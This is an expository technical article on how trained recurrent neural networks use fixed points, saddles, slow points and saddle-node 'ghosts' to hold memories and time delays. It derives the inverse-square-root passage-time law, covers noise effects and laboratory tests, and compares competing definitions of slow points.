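# Slow points, bifurcation ghosts and bottlenecks in trained recurrent networks

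## Recurrent networks, fixed points and speed

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their activity back to one another, so its response to an input depends on earlier inputs. Engineers use these networks for sequences such as sentences and time series. Neuroscientists train them on memory tasks much like those they give to laboratory animals, then look inside for mechanisms that a brain might share. These mechanisms are hard to find because training adjusts the connection weights until the output is right, without providing an explanation of how the weights produce it.

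Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change under a fixed rule, offers one way to understand a trained recurrent network. An analyst looks for states where the network's activity would come to rest and studies the motion around them. In many trained networks, though, the activity never quite rests. It passes through regions where it changes very little from one moment to the next, and these slow regions often serve to hold a memory or time a response.

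### A state that moves

The activities of all units at one moment, taken together, make up the state x. In a network of 100 units the state is a point in a space with 100 axes, and as the activities change the point traces a path, or trajectory. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, write the rule of motion as

τ dx/dt = −x + tanh(Wx + W_in u + b)

and Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, use the same one. The matrix W holds the weights between units, u is the input, W_in holds the input weights, and b gives each unit a constant bias. The function tanh is S-shaped and squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two forces act on each unit: the term −x pulls its activity back toward zero, and the tanh term pulls it toward whatever the rest of the network and the input call for. The time constant τ sets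 the pace. Without any drive from the tanh term, a unit loses all but 37 percent of its activity in one time constant, which is 10 milliseconds in the networks of both papers.

A computer runs this equation in small steps of length Δt. Each step keeps a share 1 − Δt/τ of the old state and adds a share Δt/τ of the tanh term, so with steps of 5 milliseconds the state moves halfway to its current target each time. If Δt equals τ, the kept share is zero and the network becomes a map: new state = F(old state, input). Most work on language starts from this form. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) uses it for networks that read a sentence one word per update. *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) notes that the equation and the map have the same fixed points.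 A fixed point that is stable in the map is also stable in the equation, but one that is stable in the equation can be unstable in the map, because a full-length step can overshoot.

### Five tasks

The tasks in this literature are small by design, and most of them contain a wait.

In the delayed activation task, the network starts from a preset state and receives no cue. It must output 0 during a delay and then 1 during a response window, so the task tests only timing. Kurtkaya and colleagues note that a steady pattern of activity cannot solve it, because the two periods require different outputs.

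In delayed cue discrimination, the network must also remember a cue. It receives a brief cue of +1 or −1, then no input during the delay, and must then output the cue's sign. Kurtkaya and colleagues give each cue its own input and output channel, and in some runs they add a post-reaction period in which the output must return to zero.

In a delayed match-to-sample task, the network receives two cues separated by a delay. It must output 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so it has to retain the first cue through the delay and compare it with the second.

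The flip-flop task has no set delay. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a version with three input lines, each carrying only pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each of three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own line, regardless of the other two lines, so the network must be able to store eight combinations of signs.

In their two-point moving average task, pulses of any value between −1 and 1 arrive 5 to 30 seconds apart, and after each one the network must output the mean of the last two. It therefore has to store two continuous values, whereas in the flip-flop task it stores only signs.

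The delays are long compared with the time a single unit's activity takes to decay. In one network of Dinc and colleagues, the delay in cue discrimination lasts 50 milliseconds, or five time constants. A unit without recurrent drive would keep less than one percent of its activity over that time, so the weights between units must sustain the activity through the delay.

### Fixed points, saddles and cycles

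A fixed point is a state that satisfies x = tanh(Wx + W_in u + b), and the network stays there if nothing disturbs it. One unit is enough to show how weights create fixed points. Its equation is x = tanh(wx + b), where w is the unit's weight to itself. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that this equation has exactly one solution when w lies between 0 and 1. For greater weights it can have one, two or three, depending on the input.

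With w = 2 and b = 0, the solutions are 0 and roughly ±0.96. The slope of tanh(wx + b) at each solution determines how nearby states behave. At 0 the slope is 2, so in the step-by-step map a small displacement doubles with every step and the state moves away from 0. At the outer points the slope is about 0.17, so a displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each step. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) gives the general result that when there are three fixed points, the middle one is unstable and the outer two are stable. A stable fixed point is also called an attractor, and the states that end up at it form its basin of attraction. This one unit can store a bit because a push above zero makes it settle at 0.96, a push below zero makes it settle at −0.96, and it stays there after the push ends.

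In a network with many units, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries measure how each unit's rate of change responds to a small change in any unit. A small displacement along an eigenvector keeps its direction, and the matching eigenvalue determines how fast it grows or shrinks. The displacement decays if the eigenvalue has a negative real part in the continuous equation, or a magnitude below one in the map. Complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs, mean that the state spirals.

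Sussillo and Barak use a small system of two variables (not itself a neural network) to show what can happen with more than one direction:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

It has attractors at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2) and a third fixed point at the origin, where the Jacobian has eigenvalues of about −1.37 and +0.37. Near the origin, the state moves in quickly along one line and drifts out along another at about a quarter of that rate. The side on which it leaves determines which attractor it approaches. A fixed point with both incoming and outgoing directions is called a saddle. The incoming directions typically form the boundary between two basins, as Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues explain, so a saddle with one outgoing direction can gather trajectories from a large part of the space and sort them into two groups.

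The linear approximation from the Jacobian is guaranteed to match the true motion near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. Slow motion comes from eigenvalues at or close to that border, so this guarantee is weakest in slow regions.

Instead of settling, a network can fall into a limit cycle, a closed path that it follows repeatedly. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained networks on delayed activation, a task with nothing periodic in it, and found that some used slow points to wait and came to rest after the trial, while others ran on a limit cycle and kept producing the same sequence. Both kinds gave equivalent results during the trial.

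A fixed point can also explain an oscillation. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to output a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input specified. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation with exactly two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues there closely matched the target frequency, even though the state circled well away from the point. These fixed points exist only while the input is on, because the input is part of the network's dynamics. When the dynamics keep changing, the fixed point moves. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes an image classifier, the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the attractor shifts at every update and the state follows about one update behind.

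### Speed, and how to search for slow places

Write F(x) for the right-hand side of the equation of motion, so that dx/dt = F(x). The speed at a state is the length of the vector F(x). Sussillo and Barak work with half its square:

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The formula for q is the same as that for the kinetic energy of a body with unit mass. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else, and an optimizer can minimize it. For a discrete-time map, the distance between a state and its successor replaces F. Later papers scale q differently. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) divides it by the number of units, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) drops the ½, so values of q from different studies are not directly comparable.

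The single unit shows how q can be small without being zero. With w = 2, raising the bias b to about 0.53 makes the lower attractor and the middle fixed point merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. At b = 0.55 only the upper fixed point remains, yet at x ≈ −0.72 the activity changes by less than 0.01 per time constant. With τ as the unit of time, q there is about 0.00004. This local minimum of speed is a type of slow point called a ghost. Not every slow point is a minimum, because close to any fixed point there are states with small q from which the speed falls further in some direction.

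Running the network until it settles finds attractors, and running the equation backward finds points that repel in every direction, but neither finds saddles or ghosts. Sussillo and Barak's method can find all of these types, and it is still the usual one. They run the trained network on its task, record the states it visits, and pick a random subset as starting points. From each start, an optimizer moves x downhill on q while the weights stay fixed. They repeat this many times because q can have many minima. If q ends at the level of the optimizer's numerical tolerance, they call the result a fixed point; if the descent stops at a minimum above that level, they call it a ghost. To collect slow points in general, they stop the descent as soon as q drops below a chosen cutoff. For tasks with brief input pulses, they set the input to zero. Starting from visited states keeps the search near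 the part of the space that the task uses, but the method reaches only points downhill from its starts, so it can miss fixed points.

Sussillo and Barak searched a flip-flop network of 1,000 units from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors that served as memories, one for each combination of signs. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other sixteen were saddles between memories, each with one unstable direction. To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition and raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle, until the pulse was strong enough for them to cross to the new memory. Nobody had designed the saddles into the network, and some pairs of memories had more than one between them.

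### Why slow points count

Fixed points explain nearly all of the flip-flop network's behavior, but much less of the moving-average network's. A designer would probably solve the moving-average task with a plane attractor, a two-dimensional sheet of fixed points with one axis for each remembered pulse. The trained 100-unit network had only two fixed points, along with a sheet of slow points. Each slow point had two eigenvalues near zero and all others strongly negative, so the state fell quickly onto the sheet and then hardly moved along it. Sussillo and Barak had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to make the drift visible, while an ordinary trial took about 30. A search for exact fixed points alone would have missed the sheet, which stored the two numbers.

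The simplest reason to care about slow points is that trials are finite. Few realistic tasks require endless memory or perfect precision, so a state that drifts negligibly before the answer is due works as well as one that never drifts. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) applies the same standard to networks that read documents, treating a point as effectively fixed if a state there barely moves over the length of an average document. Its numerical experiments could not determine whether any of the slow points were exactly fixed.

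Noise moves the state even at a true attractor, so an observer may be unable to tell an attractor from a slow point if the noise is larger than the drift at the slow point.

Slow points can also steer trajectories. In a second two-variable example, Sussillo and Barak let a saddle and an attractor merge and disappear, and the remaining ghost still drew surrounding trajectories into one common path. Searching only for fixed points would find none in that system and leave the path unexplained.

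Trained networks and brains are imperfect, and a method that requires exact zeros of q would fail when small imperfections remove them. Sussillo and Barak tested whether their slow points survive such imperfections by adding random noise to the recurrent weights of the moving-average network. With noise of standard deviation 0.006, the output drifted visibly and q rose at every slow point, but the sheet stayed in about the same place and the mean squared error remained below 0.01 on average.

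Sussillo and Barak argue that the Jacobian is still informative at a slow point that is not a fixed point, within limits. Near a slow point the motion has a constant part (the leftover drift), a part proportional to the displacement, and a curved remainder. The linear description holds where the proportional part outweighs both of the others, which is in a ring around the point. Inside the ring the drift dominates, and outside it the curvature does. They checked this by replacing the moving-average network with a chain of linear systems, at each moment using the one that belonged to the nearest slow point. When a new pulse arrived, the chain stored its value with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but moved the previous pulse into the older slot with an error of 0.074. If the stored values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the larger error is over a fifth of their variance, so the linear approximation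 captured the mechanism better than the exact values.

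## How a vanished fixed point slows the state

The single unit with weight 2 and bias 0.55 slows down near −0.72 although it has no fixed point there. How long the slowdown lasts depends on how far the bias has passed the value at which the two lower fixed points merged. The simplest equation that behaves this way has one variable and one parameter:

dx/dt = r + x²

This equation is the normal form of the saddle-node bifurcation, which means that the motion near almost any merger of two fixed points reduces to it after a change of variables. The parameter r is the distance past the bifurcation.

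### Before, at and after the merger

When r is negative, the right-hand side, r + x², is zero at x = −√|r| and x = +√|r|. Its slope, 2x, is negative at the left point, which attracts, and positive at the right point, which repels. A small displacement from the attractor shrinks at the rate 2√|r|, so it falls to 37 percent of its size in 5 time units at r = −0.01 and in 50 at r = −0.0001. The attractor therefore pulls the state back more slowly as r approaches zero, even before it disappears.

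At r = 0 the two fixed points coincide at x = 0, and the slope there is zero. A state that starts at −1 follows x = −1/(1 + t), so it reaches −0.1 after 9 time units and −0.01 after 99, but it never reaches zero. A state just to the right of zero moves away, so the merged point attracts from the left and repels on the right.

When r is positive, no fixed point remains and the state always moves to the right. It moves slowest at x = 0, where its speed is r and q is r²/2. This speed minimum is the ghost. The slope 2x changes from negative to positive there, so neighboring states draw closer together on the way in and move apart on the way out. Near a saddle, the largest eigenvalue instead stays positive throughout the slow region. In *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024) use this difference to tell a ghost from a saddle.

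### The passage time

To cross a short distance dx at speed r + x², the state needs the time dx/(r + x²). The passage from −L to L takes the sum of these times:

T = ∫ dx/(r + x²) = (2/√r) arctan(L/√r)

For small r the arctangent approaches π/2, which gives

T ≈ π/√r

This is the exact time to cross the whole line from minus to plus infinity. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, evaluates the integral from −1 to 1. At r = 0.01, crossing that interval takes 29.4 time units and crossing the whole line takes 31.4. For an interval from −L to L, the difference is close to 2/L for any small r, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the delay as the delay grows.

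The state spends half of the total passage time within √r of the ghost and nine tenths within about 6.3√r. At r = 0.0001, it spends about 283 of the 314 time units between −0.063 and 0.063. This short stretch is the bottleneck. The exact start and end points hardly affect the delay if both lie outside it.

A network can also begin its wait at the ghost itself, as in the model that Dinc and colleagues trained on delayed activation. With x = 0 at the start, the solution is

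x(t) = √r tan(√r t)

and it goes to infinity at t = π/(2√r), which is half of the full passage time. A real network does not go to infinity. Once x is no longer small, the terms that the normal form leaves out take over, and they may lead the state to another fixed point. During the slow part these terms hardly matter. While x is about as large as √r, the terms r and x² are of equal size and a cubic term is smaller by a further factor of √r.

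In both formulas, the delay is proportional to 1/√r, so a delay ten times as long requires r to be a hundred times smaller.

The factor π also has a geometric explanation. When r becomes positive, the fixed points at ±√(−r) move off the real line to the imaginary numbers ±i√r, where the slope 2x equals ±2i√r. A purely imaginary slope means rotation, here with a period of 2π/(2√r), or π/√r. The trip along the real line takes exactly one such period. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) works this out for a step-by-step map that describes the extinction of a species, and traces the two vanished fixed points to a pair of spirals in the complex plane, just above and below the real line. The state has to pass through the narrow channel between the spirals. The width of this channel determines the delay, and the inverse square root follows directly from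 the eigenvalues at the spirals.

### Why the inverse square root is the usual law

A rough estimate gives the exponent. The state moves slowly where x² is no larger than r, a stretch of length about √r. Its speed there is about r, so crossing the stretch takes a time of about √r/r = 1/√r.

The estimate requires only that the speed at the minimum is proportional to r and that it rises as the square of the distance from the minimum. Kuehn uses a standard theorem to give the conditions under which a system of any dimension has both properties. At the moment of merger, the Jacobian must have a single zero eigenvalue, and every other eigenvalue must correspond to clear growth or decay. A small change in the parameter must change the speed in proportion, and the speed must have nonzero curvature along the slow direction. These conditions typically hold, because an arbitrarily small change to the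 equations can restore them when they fail. When they hold, the other directions drop out of the calculation, so a network of a thousand units has the same exponent as a single unit.

Dinc and colleagues reach the same equation from the speed minimum, without referring to the merger. The gradient of q is the transposed Jacobian multiplied by the velocity F. At a minimum of q this product is zero, so if the speed there is not zero, the direction of flow must be one along which the velocity has no linear change. The first correction to the speed along the flow is therefore quadratic:

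dx/dt = γ + βx²

where x is the distance from the ghost along the flow, γ is the speed at the ghost and β is half the second derivative of the speed. Dinc and colleagues assume that the ghost attracts the state in all other directions and that β is not zero. Multiplying x by β turns the equation into the normal form with r = γβ, so the passage time is

T = π/√(γβ)

Since q is γ²/2, the time can also be written as π/(√β (2q)^(1/4)).

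For the single unit with bias 0.55, the ghost has γ ≈ 0.0086 and β = √2, so r is about 0.012 and the formula predicts a passage of about 28 time constants. Integrating the unit's equation from −1 to 0 gives about 25, and most of the difference comes from the finite start and end points. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, this one unit delays its activity by a quarter of a second. If a network runs as a map, with one full update per step, γ is the distance the state moves in a step, and the same formula gives the number of steps, provided that number is large.

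The exponent changes when the speed has no quadratic term at its minimum. If the speed there is r + x⁴, the minimum is flatter and the state moves slowly over a distance of about r^(1/4). Dividing this distance by the speed r gives a time proportional to r^(−3/4), and integrating gives the full passage time, (π/√2) r^(−3/4). At r = 0.0001 the passage takes about 2,220 time units, seven times as long as the 314 for a quadratic minimum. For a general even power m, Kuehn finds that the time scales as r^(−(m−1)/m), which approaches 1/r as m grows. Kuehn expects the quadratic term to vanish exactly mainly in systems with a built-in symmetry.

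A second exception arises when an experimenter varies a parameter p that enters the equation as, for example, r = p². The delay then grows as 1/p, although its dependence on r has not changed. An exponent fitted against a weight or a bias therefore depends on how that weight or bias changes the speed minimum.

Sharp minima produce much shorter delays. For a speed of r + |x|, which has a kink at the bottom, Kuehn finds that the delay grows only as the logarithm of 1/r. At r = 0.0001 the passage from −1 to 1 takes about 18 time units, compared with 312 for the parabola. For r + √|x| it takes about 4 however small r becomes. The kinked case is relevant to recurrent networks with rectified linear units, whose response has a corner at zero. The inverse square root law does not apply when a speed minimum lies on such a corner, but it does apply to the tanh networks in this literature, because tanh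 is smooth everywhere.

Physicists have also used the exponent to compare theories. In some crystals the electrons form a charge-density wave, a periodic pattern that slides and carries current only above a threshold voltage. Just above the threshold, the current starts after a delay. Strogatz and Westervelt (1989), in *Predicted power laws for delayed switching of charge-density waves*, analyzed three models of this delay. In each model the delay follows a power law in the distance above threshold, but one model has a different exponent from the other two, so measurements of the delay could distinguish it from them.

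### A ghost in two dimensions

In the two-variable example of Sussillo and Barak, where a ghost draws the surrounding trajectories into a common path, the whole calculation can be done by hand. The equations are

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The second variable is at rest on the line x₂ = x₁, and the first is at rest on the parabola x₂ = x₁² + ¼ + a. Fixed points are where the two curves cross. For negative a they cross at an attractor, x₁ = ½ + √|a|, and a saddle, x₁ = ½ − √|a|. Raising a lifts the parabola until it only touches the line, at (½, ½), when a = 0. For positive a there is a gap between the curves.

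The ghost lies in the middle of this gap, at (½, ½ + a/2). Inserting that point into the equations gives −a/2 for both velocities, so the speed is a/√2 and

q = a²/4

The Jacobian at the ghost has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 0, so a displacement in that direction neither grows nor shrinks. Its eigenvalue along (1, −1) is −2, so a displacement in that direction decays at rate 2. Sussillo and Barak give this second eigenvalue as −√2 in both their manuscript and the journal article, but the two eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is −2. The error does not affect their conclusion that the ghost attracts along one axis while the state drifts slowly along the other.

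The fast decay reduces the problem to one dimension. After a few time units the state lies close to the diagonal, and x₁ and x₂ both nearly equal ½ + y for some small y. Adding the two equations eliminates x₂ from the right-hand side and leaves

dy/dt = −(a + y²)/2

This is the normal form with the direction reversed and the speed halved. The passage time is therefore twice as long as π/√a:

T ≈ 2π/√a

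Dinc and colleagues' formula, π/√r, gives the same result. In this system γ is a/√2 and β is 1/(2√2), so r = a/4 and π/√r = 2π/√a.

For a = 0.02 the passage takes about 44 time units. For a = 0.0002, a hundred times closer to the bifurcation, it takes about 444. Starting and finishing at a finite distance again shortens the passage by a fixed amount. From y = 1 to y = −1, the passage at a = 0.02 takes about 40. Sussillo and Barak draw this system at a = 0.3, where the formula gives only 11.5, though it is rough so far from the bifurcation. Even there, the decay across the diagonal is fast enough to make the funnel visible.

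Since a = 2√q, the passage time can be written in terms of the quantity that a search for slow points measures:

T ≈ 4.44 q^(−1/4)

The delay is proportional to q^(−1/4), so q is a coarse measure of it. As a falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, q falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, but the delay grows only tenfold. The constant of proportionality is 4.44 here, 2.64 for the plain normal form and 2.22 for the single tanh unit, because β differs between them. A ghost with q = 10⁻⁴ therefore delays the state by 44, 26 and 22 time units in these three systems, respectively.

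### Noise on both sides of the bifurcation

So far the difference between r slightly below zero and r slightly above zero has been absolute. The state stays forever in one case and leaves in the other. Random disturbances remove this distinction. To include them, add a noise term to the normal form:

dx/dt = r + x² + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here ξ(t) is white noise, meaning random kicks that are independent from one moment to the next. The constant D sets their strength, and noise alone would increase the variance of x by 2D per unit time.

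One can picture the state as a ball that rolls without inertia down a landscape of height V(x) = −rx − x³/3. For negative r the landscape has a dip at the stable fixed point and a hump at the unstable one. The height from dip to hump is the barrier:

barrier = (4/3)|r|^(3/2)

A ball in the dip rolls back after most kicks, but sooner or later a run of kicks carries it over the hump. Kramers' formula, a result of 1940 on the rates of chemical reactions, gives the mean time before this happens. For the normal form it is

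T ≈ (π/√|r|) exp(barrier/D)

The factor in front of the exponential is the time taken to pass a ghost at the same distance on the other side of the bifurcation. The exponential is the factor by which the barrier lengthens this time, and it grows very fast once the barrier exceeds D.

A landscape exists only if the equations of motion are the slope of some height function. This is generally not true of a trained network in which the weight from one unit to another differs from the weight back. *Scaling properties of noise-induced switching in a bistable tunnel diode circuit* (2019), which studies an electronic switch near its threshold, notes that the exponential form still holds in systems without a landscape if the height is replaced by a suitable quantity called the action. If β is not 1, the noise strength to insert is β²D, where D is the noise strength along the slow direction.

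Kramers assumed a barrier much higher than the noise, so the formula fails at the point of interest here, where the barrier shrinks to nothing. Hathcock and Sethna (2019), in *Reaction rates and the noisy saddle-node bifurcation*, closed this gap. They first changed the units. If one measures x in units of D^(1/3) and time in units of D^(−1/3), the noise strength drops out of the equation and only the ratio r/D^(2/3) remains. They then solved the equation for the mean time from far left to far right exactly. With the noise written in terms of D, their result is

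T = π² D^(−1/3) [Ai²(s) + Bi²(s)], with s = −r/D^(2/3)

where Ai and Bi are the Airy functions, two standard functions that any mathematical software can evaluate. For a high barrier the expression turns into Kramers' formula, and for r well above zero it turns into π/√r. Hathcock and Sethna compared it with the averages of 500 simulated escapes and found excellent agreement.

For noise of strength D = 10⁻⁴ the formula gives these mean times:

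| r | barrier divided by D | mean time with noise | time without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 13.3 | about 20 million | unlimited |
| −0.005 | 4.7 | about 5,400 | unlimited |
| −0.0018 | 1.0 | about 250 | unlimited |
| 0 | 0 | about 107 | unlimited |
| 0.0018 | none | about 68 | 74 |
| 0.005 | none | about 44 | 44 |
| 0.01 | none | about 31 | 31 |

At r = −0.01 the fixed point holds the state for longer than any experiment would last. At r = −0.0018, where the barrier equals D, it holds the state for about 250 time units, and a ghost equally far past the bifurcation holds it for about 68. These times differ by less than a factor of four, and nothing in the table changes suddenly at r = 0. Kramers' formula gives about 205 for the fixed point at r = −0.0018, which is already nearly a fifth too low.

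Noise makes a weak fixed point and a ghost hard to tell apart when |r| is below about 0.83 D^(2/3), where the barrier is no larger than D. In this range, the mean time depends more on the noise than on whether a fixed point exists. Exactly at the bifurcation, the mean time is about 5 D^(−1/3), so reducing D a thousandfold lengthens it only tenfold.

The spread of the times is more informative than their mean, at least outside this range. Escape over a high barrier is a rare random event, so the standard deviation of escape times is about equal to their mean. When noise is weak, the state leaves a ghost after nearly the same delay on every trial. Running a noisy network many times can therefore distinguish a deep attractor from a ghost, but the difference in spread shrinks as the barrier height approaches D.

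Koch and colleagues tested how noise affects the time a state spends near a ghost. They simulated the normal form with a second variable that decays to zero, and measured how long the state stayed where q was below 0.01, over 30 runs at each noise level. For a ghost with r = 0.01, the mean time stayed constant while the noise amplitude grew a hundredfold, and fell to half only when the amplitude reached about 0.1. The exact formula puts the turning point in the same region, since D^(2/3) reaches r at an amplitude of about 0.045 if the amplitude equals √(2D).

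The same test on a saddle gave a steady decline. A saddle can hold the state for a long time only if the state arrives almost exactly along an incoming direction, and every kick pushes it off that line. By contrast, all trajectories near a ghost pass through the bottleneck, wherever they enter it. A ghost is therefore more dependable than a saddle for a memory or a delay that has to work on every trial. A deep attractor is more dependable still, because noise of the same strength would not dislodge the state for millions of time units.

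### Delays in the laboratory

Trickey and Virgin (1998), in *Bottlenecking phenomenon near a saddle-node remnant in a Duffing oscillator*, tested the inverse-square-root law on a physical system. They built their experiment around an electronic circuit that obeys Duffing's equation, a standard model of an oscillator whose spring force is not proportional to its displacement. They used stochastic interrogation, which repeatedly disturbs the system at random to put it in new starting states, so that they could observe many returns. Both the experiment and their numerical simulations confirmed the law.

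A more recent experiment shows a ghost far more directly but tests the law less completely. In *Ghost State of Light*, de Boer, Toebes and colleagues (2026) sent a laser beam through a drop of olive oil between two mirrors about 10 micrometers apart. The light heats the oil, which changes its refractive index and so the amount of light that gets through. When they set the wavelength close to a saddle-node bifurcation and switched the laser from zero to 550 microwatts, the transmitted light rose quickly to a plateau, stayed there for about 12 milliseconds and then climbed to its final level. The plateau lasted about 4,000 times longer than the slowest process in the device, the oil's temperature adjustment, which takes about 3 microseconds. With the wavelength set further from the bifurcation, there was no plateau.

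The evidence for the exponent in this system comes from simulations, in which the team computed the length of the plateau without noise at several distances from the bifurcation and fitted an inverse square root. The measurements were of the effect of noise at one fixed setting. Over 1,000 runs the plateau length varied widely, and within a limited range its distribution followed a power law with exponent −3/2. The time a random walk takes to first reach a given point has the same distribution. The cavity was so close to the bifurcation that noise moved the light through the bottleneck more than drift did.

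Their simulations also showed that the one-dimensional formula, which gives the time to cross the bottleneck, applies only if the state enters it. When the simulated oil responded instantly, the state went around the bottleneck and the plateau vanished, although the distance from the bifurcation was the same. With delayed heating, the light first settles as though the oil had not warmed, which places the state at the entrance of the bottleneck. The oil then warms slowly while the light hardly changes, and the state passes through. The inverse-square-root scaling also broke down when the team made the oil's response time shorter than the decay time of the light in the cavity.

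A mechanical model has a similar requirement. *Dynamics of viscoelastic snap-through* (2018) studies a springy structure that is pushed into an inverted shape, held there and released, after which it pauses and then snaps back. Past the bifurcation, the inverted shape is no longer a resting state but leaves a ghost. The computed snap-back times follow the inverse square root only if the holding time is long compared with the logarithm of 1/√ε, where ε is the distance past the bifurcation. If the hold is too short, the material has not relaxed enough for the structure to start inside the bottleneck, and the formula no longer predicts the pause.

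## Kinds of slow region and how to tell them apart

A network's delay follows the inverse-square-root law only if the slow region is a ghost. The state also slows down near a saddle, on a slow manifold, and at speed minima where the flow pushes it out sideways, and the delay follows a different law in each case. The labels in published work don't reliably indicate which law applies, because researchers use "slow point" and "ghost" inconsistently.

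### Competing definitions

Sussillo and Barak call any state with q below a chosen cutoff a slow point, and any minimum of q above the optimizer's tolerance a ghost. Neither definition requires the point to attract nearby states, so a ghost could repel the state in fifty directions.

Dinc and colleagues define a slow point more strictly, as a local minimum of q where the speed is nonzero and q curves upward in every direction. The points on the sheet of the moving-average network generally don't meet this definition, because the descent stopped as soon as q fell below a cutoff. They define a ghost as a slow point that also attracts the state from all directions transverse to the flow.

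In *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns*, Zheng, Beck and colleagues (2024) study fluid flows and other systems that extend in space. They define a ghost as a nonzero minimum of a cost function that is zero exactly at the solutions of interest and positive elsewhere. For fixed points, their cost function is q. A ghost by this definition doesn't have to attract nearby states, and the system doesn't have to be close to a bifurcation, so they can follow a ghost to parameter values where it hardly delays the state any more. They also point out that a ghost depends on the choice of cost function as well as on the system.

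The two-variable ghost of Sussillo and Barak shows how this choice can matter. Measuring the second variable in smaller units, so that its velocity is numerically s times as large, moves the minimum of q from x₂ = ½ + a/2 to x₂ = ½ + a/(1 + s²) and changes its value from a²/4 to a²s²/(2 + 2s²). For a = 0.3 and s = 2, x₂ moves from 0.65 to 0.56 and q rises from 0.0225 to 0.036, although the trajectories and the delay stay the same. Fixed points do not move under such a change, and the shift of a ghost is proportional to a.

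Recurrent networks have this ambiguity because their equation of motion can be written for the summed input to each unit, as Sussillo and Barak do, or for each unit's output, as Dinc and colleagues do. When the external input is constant, the two forms can describe the same motion, because the summed inputs are Wx + b, where x is the vector of outputs. The velocity of the summed inputs is then W times the velocity of the outputs, so q differs between the two forms and its nonzero minima can lie at different states.

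The least confusing convention is to use "slow point" broadly, for any state with small, nonzero speed. A ghost is then a nonzero speed minimum that is close to a saddle-node bifurcation and attracts the state from all directions except that of the slow flow. Dinc and colleagues use "slow point" only for speed minima with nonzero speed.

No definition based on q covers the ghosts of limit cycles. When two limit cycles merge and vanish, the state may still follow the vanished loop for many rounds before it drifts away. It moves at full speed, so a search for small q misses this kind of ghost. Zheng and colleagues instead search over whole closed paths, minimizing a cost that measures how far the loop's direction and pace deviate from the system's own velocity. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection known for its chaotic motion, the loop they found matched the region that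 chaotic trajectories kept revisiting better than the periodic orbit at the bifurcation did. Some trained networks use limit cycles, so a network could have a ghost of this type too.

### The direction of flow at a speed minimum

At every nonzero minimum of q, the velocity and the Jacobian stand in a fixed relation. Since q is half the sum of the squared velocities F_k, its derivative with respect to x_i is

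∂q/∂x_i = Σ_k F_k ∂F_k/∂x_i

The derivatives on the right are the entries in column i of the Jacobian J. The whole gradient is therefore JᵀF, and at a minimum it is zero, which one can also write as

FᵀJ = 0

If F is not zero, it is a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue zero, meaning that FᵀJ = 0. The eigenvectors that describe growing and shrinking displacements are right eigenvectors, which multiply J from the right. A small displacement z changes the velocity by Jz, and the component of this change along the flow is proportional to FᵀJz, which is zero for every z. To first order, then, no small displacement changes the speed of the flow.

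Sussillo and Barak list three ways for the gradient of q to vanish: the velocity is zero, all entries of the Jacobian are zero, or the velocity is a "zero eigenvector" of the Jacobian. They expect the last of these to be the most common at nonzero minima in recurrent networks. They do not specify a left eigenvector, and in their two-variable example the distinction makes no difference because the Jacobian is symmetric. In a trained network, the weight from one unit to another usually differs from the weight back, and then it does matter. Take

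dx₁/dt = r + x₁²
dx₂/dt = cx₁ − x₂

The speed minimum is at the origin, where F = (r, 0) and the Jacobian J has rows (0, 0) and (c, −1). There FᵀJ = (0, 0), as required at a speed minimum, but JF = (0, cr). With c = 3, an analyst who checked whether JF is zero would wrongly reject a ghost.

The slow path runs along the right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, (1, c). The state does not pass exactly through the ghost, because x₂ lags behind cx₁. When x₁ is zero, x₂ is about −cr and the speed is r√(1 + c²). With c = 3, the lowest value of q along the path is ten times its value at the ghost. The passage time is still π/√r, because x₁ does not depend on x₂.

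### From many dimensions to one

The same relation reduces a ghost in a network of any size to the normal form r + x². Dinc and colleagues split the displacement from the ghost into a part along the flow and a part transverse to it. Let γ be the speed at the ghost, v the unit vector along F, and κ the displacement along v. Since vᵀJ = 0, the vector Jz is always perpendicular to v. The linear terms therefore act only on the transverse part, z⊥:

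dz⊥/dt = Jz⊥ + κJv

If all eigenvalues of J other than the zero have negative real parts, z⊥ quickly settles to a value proportional to κ. The state then lies close to a line with direction u, where u is the right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, scaled so that its component along v is 1. Along v no linear term remains, which leaves the equation already given for the motion near a ghost:

dκ/dt = γ + βκ²

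Here β is half the second derivative, along u, of the velocity component in the direction v. As before, r = γβ.

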